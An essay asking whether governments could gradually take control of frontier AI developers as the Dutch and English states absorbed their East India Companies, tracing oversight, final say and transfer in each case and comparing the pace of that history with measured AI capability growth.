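# Could states absorb frontier AI companies gradually, as they absorbed the chartered trading companies?

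## What it means for a state to absorb a company, and how fast AI is changing

A chartered company was a trading business whose rights came from a written state grant called a charter. From the late sixteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, European governments used such companies to trade, and often to fight and rule, in places their officials could not reach. The Dutch and English East India Companies both ended under state control, the Dutch company at the end of the eighteenth century and the English one in 1858, when the British Crown took over its Indian territories. Several writers have recently compared them with today's technology companies. Some of these writers mean frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

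If the comparison holds, governments might slowly take the most important decisions away from frontier AI companies, one law at a time. In the English case, 85 years passed between the first statute regulating the company and the state's takeover of it. AI systems change a good deal in a single year, so it matters whether a state could go through the same steps much faster, and what made states move quickly in the past.

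Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026), in *Outsourcing the final frontier*, a working paper from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, compare the East India Companies with SpaceX, whose share of all mass launched into orbit rose from under 10 per cent in 2014 to nearly 80 per cent in 2025. They suggest that the pattern may extend to AI. The historian William Dalrymple compared the English company with the large US technology companies in a 2026 New York Times article. According to the news site Common Dreams, he took the English company's end as proof that states can master corporations, but doubted that present governments have the courage to do so. *The Invisible Charter*, a 2026 workshop paper, applies the comparison directly to AI developers, but focuses on the risk to countries that come to depend on foreign models they cannot audit, copy or refuse.

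The charter that the English Crown first granted the East India Company in 1600 empowered it to make treaties, govern territory, administer justice and wage war. Charters usually granted a monopoly too. The Dutch East India Company, for example, held the sole right to Dutch trade east of the Cape of Good Hope. Governments argued that nobody would fund such long and risky voyages without a monopoly. Abroad, the companies minted coins and judged disputes among their employees and subjects. The English company's army passed 200,000 men at its peak, which on Dalrymple's figures was twice the size of England's own. Historians have coined the term "company-states" for them.

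AI developers hold no charter, which weakens part of the comparison. Charters came up for renewal, and Marcuzzi and Terzi observe that each renewal gave the government an occasion to extract concessions. OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing comparable to renew. Nor does any document list the public powers these companies hold, which makes it harder to say when they acquired one. Marcuzzi and Terzi think the state's dependence does carry over. A government in a race with a rival power has little reason to curb the company that is winning the race for it, and the longer it waits, the fewer alternatives it has.

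### Oversight, final say and transfer

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that "nationalization", the usual term for a government takeover of AI companies, obscures about as much as it clarifies, because the current dispute is over who has custody of the models, who may use them, and who decides on their release. Formal seizure is the most extreme of a wide range of measures. The essay predicts that the United States will first require reporting and testing, then require permission for certain training runs and releases, and then move some development into classified government work. It would nationalize the companies outright only if it found those steps inadequate, or after a crisis.

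The historical cases need a coarser division that fits both a spice-trading company and a software company. Here, nationalization means only state ownership. Absorption means the whole process by which a state takes over a company's powers, and it has three stages.

Binding oversight begins when the law requires the company to report to the state or obey its rules. The company still makes the decisions. President Biden's 2023 executive order, for example, required developers of powerful models to give the government information, including safety test results, but let them decide what to build and sell. A government can stay at this stage indefinitely.

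The state has the final say when it can legally overrule the company on the most important decisions, whoever owns the shares. From 1784, British ministers could overrule the English East India Company's directors on how India was governed. The act that gave them this power left the charter intact, and private shareholders still owned the company for decades afterward.

Transfer is the formal passing of powers, assets or ownership to the state. It need not include the whole company. The Hudson's Bay Company, another British chartered company, gave up its chartered privileges and its lands, which went to Canada in 1869, but continued as a business. Transfer also need not give the state the final say, since a government may buy part of a company and leave the managers in charge. The US government has taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and Marcuzzi and Terzi recommend minority stakes for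 space companies because they would give the state some strategic rights without operational control. A state can also take over a company that it has controlled only weakly. Attempts to rein in the Dutch company had failed, and it was effectively bankrupt by the time the state took it.

So the stages often come in this order, but not always, and a government that owns a company may control it less than one that only regulates it. For AI, having the final say probably matters more than ownership. A state that can block a model's release controls the decision it cares about most, and it can leave the payroll, lawsuits and electricity contracts to the shareholders.

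### The intervals

To compare cases as far apart as an eighteenth-century trading company and a twentieth-century steelworks, one needs the same dates from each. Four intervals serve here:

- from the company's gaining a power to the first binding oversight of that power;
- from the first binding oversight to the state's final say;
- from the final say to transfer;
- separately, from the crisis that triggered the takeover to transfer.

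The time from crisis to takeover needs to be measured separately because it can give a very different impression of the same case. The English company lost its territories in 1858, about a year after the Indian Rebellion broke out but 85 years after the Regulating Act of 1773. Both intervals are correct, so the same case can be used to argue that states act quickly or that they act slowly. Marcuzzi and Terzi conclude from the chartered companies that governments tended to step in only when the consequences of inaction had become politically hard to ignore, which would make the interval from the crisis more informative. But the government of India that ministers took over in 1858 was one they had already been supervising for generations. A state that faced a comparable crisis without that history of supervision might need much longer, or might do the job badly.

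Every one of these dates involves some judgment. Historians can disagree about which statute first placed real limits on a company, and a crisis is easier to identify in hindsight. Where a state skipped a stage, the interval has no value, and entering zero would make the state look faster than it was.

### How fast AI is changing

The most widely used measure of AI's pace comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR pays professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve to show how the model's chance of success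 falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 per cent.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works unattended. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that the people used for comparison are closer to a new hire than to someone who knows the project, and that the tasks are tidier than most paid work.

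The horizon has grown exponentially. If it stands at *H* today and doubles every *d* days, then after *t* days it stands at *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*), so a modest difference in *d* makes a large difference to the horizon after a year. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time. The last column below is calculated from the newer figures.

| Period | Doubling time, older tasks | Doubling time, newer tasks | Growth in a year |
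|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

In the newer set, the GPT-4 of March 2023 had a horizon of three and a half minutes and Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had one of 320 minutes, with an uncertainty range of about three to twelve hours. The 89-day figure also calls for some caution because it rests on a short period and few models, a change of tasks alone moved it by 20 days, and in March 2026 METR corrected a mistake that had affected its measurements. Other estimates put the doubling time at around four months, which would multiply the horizon by eight in a year. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already raised that rate as a possibility for 2024, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on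 Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, gives it as the pace of METR's earlier chart.

By the spring of 2026 the test could no longer reliably measure the best models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reports METR's next round of measurements. The new suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and the models did worse on these. Newsroom America reports that when the models were asked to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of their designs useful.

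The growth rate of AI time horizons looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in the human timings and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, while the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The error in the horizons matters less for a comparison with the speed of governments, which depends mainly on the growth rate.

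A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, suggests a similar pace. The research organisation Epoch AI calculates it by combining many tests into one score. Epoch estimates that the best models' score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that METR's horizon at 80 per cent success doubles with about every five points on the index. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months. This is weak confirmation, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested.

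Naam argues that such scores are a poor guide to performance on real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google have published on their internal use of AI, he estimates that models succeed 80 per cent of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating from test scores gives horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. An expert who knows the project may need only a tenth of the time METR's outsiders take, but that explains a factor of ten at most. Naam also finds that the real-work horizon at OpenAI lengthened far more slowly between June and October than one would expect from the charts.

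OpenAI's figures do show quick improvement at a lower standard of reliability. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubles from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. The rate varies with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

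AI progress may be speeding up. Researchers from METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR put the range at 1.3 to 3 times and estimated that AI's help with the research accounts for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, but the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whom Naam cites, think that increased spending and other inputs account for much of it.

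METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who complains that the report "is missing too much". The doubling at Anthropic is best treated as a serious but unverified estimate for one company.

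All of these figures measure what models can do, not how much governments depend on the companies that make them. A model's horizon could double three times in a year without any ministry coming to rely on it. A company can also gain power over a state without any technical advance, because the state has no other supplier. When President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, the company's chief executive threatened to retire the capsule that the US government relies on to reach the International Space Station.

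An AI developer perhaps comes closest to gaining a chartered power when it alone decides who may have a dangerous model. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding weaknesses in software for general release, and gave it only to selected companies and organisations. The Cairo Review argues that by doing so Anthropic conceded the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential to treat as ordinary products.

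## The Dutch East India Company, 1602 to 1800

The Dutch East India Company, or VOC after its Dutch initials, existed for 194 years before the state removed its directors, but nearly all of the shift in control came after war broke out with Britain in December 1780. The Dutch authorities had created the company, repeatedly renewed its charter and gained more seats and supervisory rights over time, which is some evidence of slow absorption. For most of the period, however, these rights had little effect on how the company ruled in Asia.

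### How the state created the company

Dutch merchants began sending fleets to Asia in 1595, and within a few years competition among six small companies was ruining their profits. The Dutch Republic, a federation of seven provinces, was at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, and its leaders wanted one company strong enough to fight as well as trade. The merger "did not happen spontaneously", according to the Dutch national archives' guide *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie*, which includes a chapter on the company by the historian Femme Gaastra. The States of Holland, the assembly of the richest province, pressed for the merger. The merchants of Zeeland feared domination by Amsterdam and gave way only when Prince Maurits, the stadtholder (a governor from the House of Orange), intervened. On 20 March 1602 the States General, the joint assembly of the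 provinces, granted the new company a charter for 21 years.

The charter allowed the company to build forts, employ soldiers, make treaties and appoint judges in Asia, but was vague about how the company should govern there. It was far more detailed about the organisation at home, where the six old companies became six "chambers" under a central board of seventeen directors, eight of them from Amsterdam.

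The charter expired at intervals, so the States General could have tightened its terms at each renewal, but it seldom did. The first charter entitled shareholders to their money back after ten years, but the directors ignored this and the States General sided with them. At the renewal of 1622–23, shareholders won a little more say and a right to inspect the accounts. From 1647, the directors had to present accounts every four years to a committee of the States General. Binding oversight of the company's finances therefore began fairly early, but it did not extend to the company's wars, treaties or courts.

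Marcuzzi and Terzi argue that charter renewals let governments extract concessions. This was true of the VOC, though many of the concessions went to towns that wanted a share in running the company. Haarlem and Leiden, for example, each obtained a director's seat in the Amsterdam chamber in return for supporting the renewal of the 1640s. In wartime the States General sometimes asked for money or naval help. The renewal discussions did not cover the company's conduct in Asia until late in the eighteenth century, and even then, according to the Nationaal Archief guide, without any real criticism.

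The people best placed to restrain the directors were often directors themselves. In Holland the burgomasters, the chief magistrates of each chamber city, chose new directors from a shortlist of three. Most directors kept their seats until they died. Gaastra, in *The Amsterdam Capital Market and the Dutch East India Company*, finds that five or six of Amsterdam's twenty directors were always serving or former burgomasters, who informally led the chamber and usually chaired the central board. The burgomasters also controlled the Exchange Bank, which lent the company money. These arrangements gave the city governments a great deal of influence over the company but gave the States General very little.

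In 1749 the stadtholder William IV became the company's chief director, after popular unrest and a campaign by Isaac de Pinto and his allies. *Nederlandse historische bronnen 3*, a collection of Dutch historical documents, reports that the office was created for William and that the directors quibbled endlessly to limit its powers. William gained the right, previously held by the burgomasters, to choose directors from the shortlists. But neither he nor his successor, William V, took much direct interest in the company, and each sent a representative to its meetings.

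That representative could be influential. Thomas Hope, a leading Amsterdam banker, held the position from 1766 to 1770. He was entitled to chair the central board but never did, because, in Gaastra's account, he could get his way more easily from the background. The appointment of 1749 therefore let the head of the House of Orange influence the company through one well-connected man, but it created no public body with the staff or authority to examine what the company was doing.

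### Debt and supervision, 1780 to 1794

By the 1770s the trade had become much less profitable. *The East Indies*, an encyclopedia article, puts the company's expenditure in the 1640s at 42.7 million guilders and its sales at 78.4 million. In the 1770s it spent 186.5 million and sold goods for 199.6 million. The share capital was 6.4 million, so even at 12.5 per cent a year, the lowest rate the company paid before 1781, dividends over the decade would have taken about 8 million of the 13 million difference. The Asian side of the business lost money every year of the eighteenth century, and the reserves shrank.

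Even so, the company was not obviously bankrupt in 1780. By a widely repeated estimate, its assets exceeded its debts by about 62 million guilders. Gaastra nevertheless considers its position weak on the eve of the war, and much of that weakness came from the kind of debt it had. It owed about 7.6 million in bonds, which it could repay when it chose, and 18 million in short-term loans that investors had advanced against its coming auctions. In peacetime many lenders left their money in for years. When war came they wanted it back, but the fleets that should have brought goods to sell in 1782 and 1783 could not reach Europe, so the company lacked the cash to repay them.

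In February 1782 the chambers in Holland asked the province for permission to suspend payments. The province granted it, and from then on the company could borrow only with a public guarantee. The city of Amsterdam took over the 5.1 million guilders owed to the Exchange Bank, and the short-term loans became bonds at 3 per cent, with the States of Holland guaranteeing the interest. Estimates of the company's direct losses from the war, which ended in 1784, run to 43 million guilders, more than two-thirds of its net capital. The loans that kept it in business afterwards reduced its net assets to zero.

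Public funding led to public supervision of the company in the 1780s, as it had in the early 1600s. After the States General gave the company subsidies in 1606, several provinces demanded and got their own directors to watch how it spent them. The sums were far larger in the 1780s. The archivist Thomassen (1985) reports in *Inventaris van de archieven van de Hollandse Staatscommissies* that Holland lent or guaranteed three-quarters of the company's loans after 1780. In May 1782 Holland took all the company's goods and income as collateral, and in June it set up a committee to check how the company used the money.

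This committee wanted to add people chosen by the province to the board. The directors resisted any government interference, and Zeeland resisted anything that would give Holland still more weight. After four years the committee had secured only six extra directors for the Amsterdam chamber, who had to report to the States of Holland. The States General approved even this by the smallest possible majority. The Patriots, a reform party opposed to the House of Orange, backed the appointments. When William V recovered his power in 1788, the new department looked like a way to deprive him of influence, and the provinces reduced it to preparing papers for the central board.

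A stronger body followed in 1790, after the company asked for more money. Holland and Zeeland agreed to provide it in a ratio of three to one and formed a joint state committee, with four members from Holland and two from Zeeland. The directors had to consult the committee on every important matter and open all their papers to it. Delegates from Utrecht objected that the company would in effect become the property of two provinces instead of belonging to the whole Republic. The States General accepted the plan anyway, on condition that the committee would disband once the company repaid its loans. Thomassen describes the arrangement as putting the company under guardianship.

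At the end of 1791 the two provinces went further and authorised the committee, subject to certain conditions, to devise savings in the Netherlands and introduce them immediately. This came close to giving the state the final say, at least over the business at home. Oddly, the committee used its authority to have a trading house, Cohen & Cie, secretly agree to set minimum prices for the company's goods and to buy them at those prices if necessary.

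Reforming the administration in Asia proved harder. The Republic sent two commissioners, Sebastiaan Nederburgh and Simon Frijkenius, to put the company's affairs in order. Nederburgh had been the directors' chief secretary. *Colonial Legacy in South East Asia* (2012) recounts that, on their arrival, the governor-general and the director-general joined the commission. These were the most senior members of the administration that the two men had come to reform. Thomassen blames corrupt and incompetent officials, at home and overseas, for delaying the reforms, which produced less than the committee had expected.

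The provinces were also becoming less able and less willing to fund the company. From late 1793 Holland paid only for getting goods from Asia to the company's auctions, and Zeeland could no longer meet its existing commitments. Holland's members of the committee began to consider how, if the company collapsed, they could rescue the trade and the overseas possessions, which were the security for the province's loans. Some kind of takeover was therefore under discussion when the government fell.

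### The takeover, 1795 to 1800

In January 1795 a French invasion and a revolution by the Patriots brought down the old Republic. William V fled to England, and the revolutionaries founded the Batavian Republic. On 30 January Holland's new assembly replaced the province's four members on the state committee.

Guill. Titsingh, a large shareholder who had inspired many of the committee's earlier proposals, was the most influential of the new members. He thought the old board useless and wanted to abolish the chambers, but he blamed the debts entirely on the war and refused to consider winding up the company. The assembly wanted to wind it up. When Titsingh and his colleagues submitted their report in June, the assembly rejected their advice, added six members to the committee and instructed it to draft a plan for abolishing the board of directors at once. The original members opposed the resulting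 plan and lost the vote.

Holland put the plan to the States General on 17 September and refused to give the company more money until the other provinces accepted it. The States General issued a decree on 24 December dismissing the directors from 1 March 1796, when a state committee of 21 members took over the management.

The States General extended the charter, at first until the end of 1798, so the company continued to exist in law after a state committee replaced its directors. The change of control is therefore better dated to 1796. The Nationaal Archief guide says that the company "had been nationalized" at this point, but the decisive step in transferring ownership came two years later, when the constitution of 1798 declared that the republic took over the company's possessions and debts.

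Historians usually date the company's legal end to 31 December 1799, when its charter expired. The archive guide is inconsistent, with the charter revoked on 1 January 1800 in one passage and running until 31 December 1800 in another. The discrepancy matters little for the question of control, because the state committee remained in charge until a Council for the Asiatic Possessions replaced it in May 1800. Both bodies followed the company's old rules because nobody had written new ones.

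Figures for the company's debts measure different things. The estimate of 62 million guilders for 1780 is the company's assets minus its debts, while Gaastra's figure of well over 100 million for March 1796 is for debts alone. Not all of that debt was a new burden on the public, because Holland had already lent or guaranteed most of what the company borrowed after 1780.

After 1780 the company paid dividends only to shareholders who took part in certain of its loans, and after 1796 its shares were worthless. Creditors did better, at least formally, because they now had a claim on the state. In the Netherlands the new managers dismissed staff and dismantled workshops, and in 1803 three of the six chambers closed permanently.

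Overseas, the company's fate depended largely on whether the British arrived. William V wrote from exile in February 1795 telling the company's officials to admit British forces, and Britain soon held more than half of the Dutch territories in the East. Officials on Java and at the trading posts in Canton and Japan carried on under the Dutch flag. Pieter van Overstraten, the governor-general at Batavia, the company's Asian capital, stayed in office when the charter lapsed and governed for the state instead. A thorough reorganisation came only years later, under Governor-General Herman Willem Daendels, shortly before Britain took Java too in 1811.

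### How gradual was it?

Binding oversight of the company's accounts took 45 years to arrive, from 1602 to 1647. Binding oversight of its government of Asian territory took about 188 years, because before 1790 no public body had a general right to be consulted and to see the papers. Later changes came much faster. The directors were dismissed 14 years after Holland created its first supervisory committee, and two years later the constitution transferred the company's possessions and debts to the state. The state took control a little over 15 years after the outbreak of war and about 13 months after the revolution.

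There was a gradual phase, but it began in 1782. It made the final step easier, because the committee that drafted the plan for abolishing the board was a direct continuation of the one set up in 1790, had inherited its files, and knew the company's finances. A revolutionary government starting without any of this would probably have needed longer than 13 months.

But supervision alone had not removed the directors. They had accepted the committees because they could not borrow without the provinces, but they kept their positions through 14 years of insolvency. The revolution removed the stadtholder, whose rights over the company had complicated earlier reforms, and brought in an assembly willing to overrule even its own experts. Given that Holland's commissioners were planning for a collapse by 1794, the company would probably have ended up in public hands without a revolution, but perhaps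 some years later and with more of its old management.

The Dutch state gained power over the company because the company was insolvent, and a change of regime allowed the state to use that power fully. A government dealing with a frontier AI developer that had plenty of private investors would have neither advantage, and it could not expect the developer's directors to accept a supervisory committee in return for a loan. The English company's statutes are a better example of absorption by legislation.

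## The English East India Company, 1765 to 1874

The English East India Company stayed in business through its worst financial crisis, so the British state never had the leverage over it that the Dutch provinces had over the insolvent VOC. Parliament instead removed the company's powers by statute. It did so when the company was in trouble or its charter was up for renewal, and did little in the long intervals between.

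### From the revenues of Bengal to the Regulating Act

In 1765 the Mughal emperor Shah Alam granted the company the *diwani*, the right to collect the revenues of Bengal, Bihar and Orissa. The company's troops already dominated Bengal, and Robert Clive, its governor there, wanted the company to control the territory without formally ruling it. A puppet ruler, the nawab, therefore remained responsible for criminal justice while the company received the revenue and maintained the army. *The Government of India* (Ilbert 1922), a history of the statutes by a former clerk of the House of Commons, dates the company's territorial rule from this grant.

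Clive had suggested in 1759 that the Crown take Bengal for itself. According to an account quoted in Chandra's *The Relations Between the Court of Directors and the Board of Commissioners* (1932), William Pitt the Elder thought it unwise to leave such a possession to the company. But he also feared that so large a revenue in the Crown's hands would endanger public liberties, and he put the question off. Clive's messenger warned him that if the state neglected Bengal, the company would in time secure it.

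The state first claimed a share of the money. News of the grant had excited the shareholders, who raised their dividend from 6 to 10 per cent in 1766 and to 12.5 per cent in 1767, against the directors' advice. Parliament held an inquiry and in 1767 passed five acts, which capped the dividend at 10 per cent and required the company to pay the Treasury £400,000 a year for two years. In exchange, the company kept its territories and their revenues. A similar five-year bargain followed in 1769. These acts regulated only the company's finances and shareholders' votes, not how it governed Bengal, and they gave the Treasury an interest in the revenue it collected there.

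The company owed more than £6 million and supported an army of about 30,000 men, although both bargains were based on the assumption that it was making enormous profits. In 1769 Hyder Ali, the ruler of Mysore, defeated its forces in the south and dictated the peace, and in 1770 a famine killed more than a third of the people of Bengal. The directors kept declaring dividends of 12 per cent and more. In July 1772 they had to admit that the company was £1,293,000 short of what it needed for the next three months. In August their chairman told the prime minister, Lord North, that only a public loan of at least £1 million could save the company.

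North used the company's request for a loan to change how it governed. According to Chandra, the company petitioned for £1.5 million. According to Ilbert, it received £1.4 million at 4 per cent interest. Until the company repaid the loan, Parliament limited its dividend to 6 per cent and suspended its annual payment of £400,000 to the government. The company also had to submit its accounts to the Treasury every six months.

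A second law, the Regulating Act of 1773, dealt with India. Parliament declared in its preamble that the company's charters had proved too weak to prevent abuses. The act placed Bengal under a governor-general and a council of four, who also gained control over wars and treaties made by the company's other two governments, at Madras and Bombay. Parliament itself named the first five men, for five-year terms. The Crown would appoint the judges of a new supreme court at Calcutta. The directors had 14 days after receiving letters from the governor-general to send ministers copies of everything in them that concerned revenue, civil government or military affairs.

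In *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty*, Srivastava (2022) finds from the company's minutes that the directors fought hardest over appointments, which they called "their undoubted legal right". Appointments mattered because an exchange of letters with India took ten months, so the men sent there could start and finish a war before London knew of it. The directors said they would rather do without the loan than accept North's terms. They lost the right to choose the first governor-general and council, but the act returned those appointments to the company after five years.

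North also avoided deciding who owned Bengal. In May 1773 the Commons resolved that all territory acquired by military force or by treaty belonged to the state. North then dropped the subject, arguing that his plan left the company in possession anyway.

The act made oversight of the company binding but did little else. Ministers could read letters from India but not the directors' draft replies. Chandra calls this a half measure. Parliament let ministers see the drafts from 1781, but their control over the company remained nominal.

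### The Board of Control

The new arrangements worked badly. Three of the four councillors regularly outvoted the governor-general, Warren Hastings, until one of them died in 1776. The supreme court and the council each claimed authority over the other's officers, and once the council's soldiers drove off the sheriff's men. In 1782 the House of Commons called for Hastings's recall. The directors agreed, but the company's private shareholders overruled them. The directors withdrew the order in October, and Hastings stayed in office.

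The following year Charles James Fox, a minister in a coalition with North, introduced a bill to replace the directors and shareholders with seven commissioners. The bill would name the commissioners, who would serve for four years unless either House of Parliament asked for their removal. They would have complete power over the company's territories and commerce, and appoint and dismiss everyone in its service. Opponents denounced the bill as a device for giving Fox and his friends the patronage of India. This was the right to fill many well-paid posts, which a government could use to reward its supporters. The bill passed the Commons easily, but George III intervened to have the Lords defeat it, and then dismissed the government.

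William Pitt the Younger, who replaced the Fox-North coalition, had attacked Fox's bill, but his own India Act of 1784 rested on the same principle, that the company should answer permanently to a body representing the government. Unlike Fox's bill, it left patronage with the company. The act created a Board of Control of six commissioners, including the chancellor of the exchequer and a secretary of state, and the king could dismiss any of them.

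The Board exercised its power mainly through the company's letters. The directors drafted each despatch to India and submitted it to the Board, which could approve, reject or rewrite it. The directors then had to send the Board's version. If they delayed, the Board could have its own orders sent without their agreement. Secret orders went through a committee of no more than three directors, who forwarded them to India without telling their colleagues. The shareholders could no longer reverse decisions that the Board had approved. The Crown could recall any company official in India, including the governor-general.

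From 1784, ministers legally had the final say on civil government, revenue and war. The directors still ran the trade and chose the officials.

The first serious test came in 1788, when the Board ordered four royal regiments to India and charged the cost to Indian revenue. The directors objected that, under an act of 1781, they had to pay only for troops they had requested. They had lost the final say in 1784, but their objection still forced ministers to return to Parliament, where Pitt settled the matter with another act. The act confirmed the Board's power but made concessions to the directors. It limited the number of troops the Board could charge to India and stopped the Board from raising a salary or awarding a gratuity without the consent of the directors and Parliament.

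Appointments gave the directors a more lasting influence, because they chose most of the people who would carry out the Board's orders. The most senior posts were a partial exception. Lord Cornwallis refused to become governor-general in 1786 unless he could overrule his council, and Parliament changed the law for him. Ilbert describes the directors as completely subordinate to the Board in law, yet thinks that patronage and their power to revise policy left them a substantial share in governing India. Chandra calls the system a "dyarchy", two bodies with overlapping jurisdiction that usually found ways to avoid open conflict.

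Distance limited both of them. The 1784 act declared that schemes of conquest were repugnant to "the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation", and forbade the governor-general to start a war without authority from London, except in response to hostilities or preparations for them. Lord Wellesley, governor-general from 1798 to 1805, nevertheless annexed territory on a large scale and left the company in financial difficulty again. The Board's legal power was considerably weaker over a determined official five months' sail away than over the directors in London.

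### The company's claim to rule in its own right

The reforms of 1773 and 1784 followed a financial crisis and reports of misgovernment. Srivastava argues that the state was also reacting to a change in what the company claimed to be. The study draws on the records of all 16,740 meetings of directors and shareholders between 1678 and 1795. Srivastava counted how often the company's sovereignty was on the agenda of directors' meetings from 1750 to 1775, and also looked for claims about "rights", because the word "sovereignty" was not yet well established.

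The count rises around peace agreements with the French in 1753 and 1765 and with the VOC in 1761, rises again after the grant of Bengal's revenues, and is highest in 1773. Srivastava concludes that negotiating with other powers made the company spell out what it was entitled to, and that it came to regard its authority as its own rather than lent by the Crown. In their petitions, the directors defended their "rights, privileges, and inheritances" against a rival company in 1698, but spoke only of rights in 1773.

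Some company officials went further. Clive told Parliament in 1769 that the company was sovereign over a country larger than France and Spain together, without mentioning any grant from the Crown. Hastings claimed that the company's rights over Benares, a territory it had acquired from a neighbouring ruler, came from Mughal law and custom and not from any act of Parliament. Edmund Burke, who prosecuted Hastings in an impeachment trial that began before the House of Lords in 1788, read this claim aloud and replied that the company was a "subordinate sovereign power" and that Parliament had never given anyone supreme authority. The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795, but Srivastava credits the trial with establishing that the company was answerable to Parliament for its conduct in India.

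The minutes are good evidence that the company's language changed, but weaker evidence that the change provoked the state. The count peaks in 1773, when Parliament was already legislating, so the directors may have asserted their rights because they were about to lose some of them. They also kept citing the charter, as Srivastava acknowledges. Burke is the best individual case for the argument. He defended the company's chartered rights against North in 1773, helped to write Fox's bill ten years later, and then led the prosecution of Hastings. But in between, he sat on a parliamentary committee that collected extensive evidence of tyranny and corruption in India, and that evidence might have changed his mind without any theory of sovereignty.

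### Four renewals, 1793 to 1853

The 1793 charter renewal transferred very little to the state. Pitt was at the height of his power, the new war with France occupied Parliament, and India's finances looked tolerable. The company kept its trading monopoly for another 20 years and promised the Treasury £500,000 a year from a surplus that never appeared.

By 1813 the company had stronger opponents. Napoleon had closed Europe's ports to British merchants, who demanded access to Asian ports. At the end of 1811 Lord Melville, the president of the Board, told the directors that ministers would not recommend renewing the company's charter unless the directors admitted private merchants and their ships to the Indian trade. The directors replied that they could not govern India without the profits of their monopoly. This was hard to believe, because the company's accounts mixed trade with tax revenue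 so thoroughly that nobody could tell whether the Indian trade made a profit. The company admitted that most or all of its commercial profit came from tea, and ministers let it keep the tea trade and its monopoly of trade with China.

The Charter Act of 1813 opened the rest of the Indian trade to British subjects and made the company keep separate accounts for commerce and government. It required the Crown's approval for the highest appointments. It also affirmed the Crown's "undoubted sovereignty" over the company's territories, settling the question that North had dropped 40 years earlier.

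The act of 1833 took away the company's China and tea monopolies and ordered it to close its commercial operations, but left it governing India for another 20 years, now in trust for the Crown. The shareholders received generous terms. Their dividend of 10.5 per cent, £630,000 a year in all, became a charge on India's revenues, and so on its taxpayers, until Parliament chose to buy them out at £200 for every £100 of stock. The company also had to pay £2 million into a fund that would grow at compound interest to £12 million, enough to buy all the stock at that price.

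The last renewal, in 1853, set no fixed term and let the company govern until Parliament decided otherwise. The act reduced the number of directors from 24 to 18, six of them appointed by the Crown. It also took away the directors' patronage by making candidates for the Indian civil service compete for posts under rules made by the Board. The directors had kept this power for 69 years after losing the final say on policy.

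### Rebellion and takeover, 1857 to 1874

In May 1857 Indian soldiers in the company's Bengal army mutinied, and a large part of northern India rose in rebellion. By February 1858 Lord Palmerston's government had introduced a bill to transfer the government of India to the Crown. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, who worked for the company, wrote its defence, but the Commons gave the bill a second reading by a large majority.

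Palmerston then lost office over an unrelated bill. His successors proposed a council for India, with some members elected by holders of East India stock and by the citizens of Manchester and other large towns. Ilbert wrote that this scheme "died of ridicule". Ministers then based a third bill on resolutions agreed by the House, and Parliament passed it on 2 August 1858 as *An Act for the better Government of India*.

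The act transferred the territories and all the company's powers of government to the Crown. It gave a secretary of state the powers that the directors, the shareholders and the Board had held, rather than creating a new administration. The staff of the company's head office and of the Board became his staff. A council of 15 advised him. The company's directors elected seven of its first members from among current and former directors, and most members had to have lived or served in India for at least ten years. The secretary of state could overrule the council on most questions if he recorded his reasons, and could send secret orders without consulting it, much as the Board had done.

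Queen Victoria's proclamation announced the change in India on 1 November. The change took longer in the armed forces. The company's European soldiers protested in 1859 about the terms of their transfer, and Parliament abolished their separate force in 1860. The company's navy lasted until 1863.

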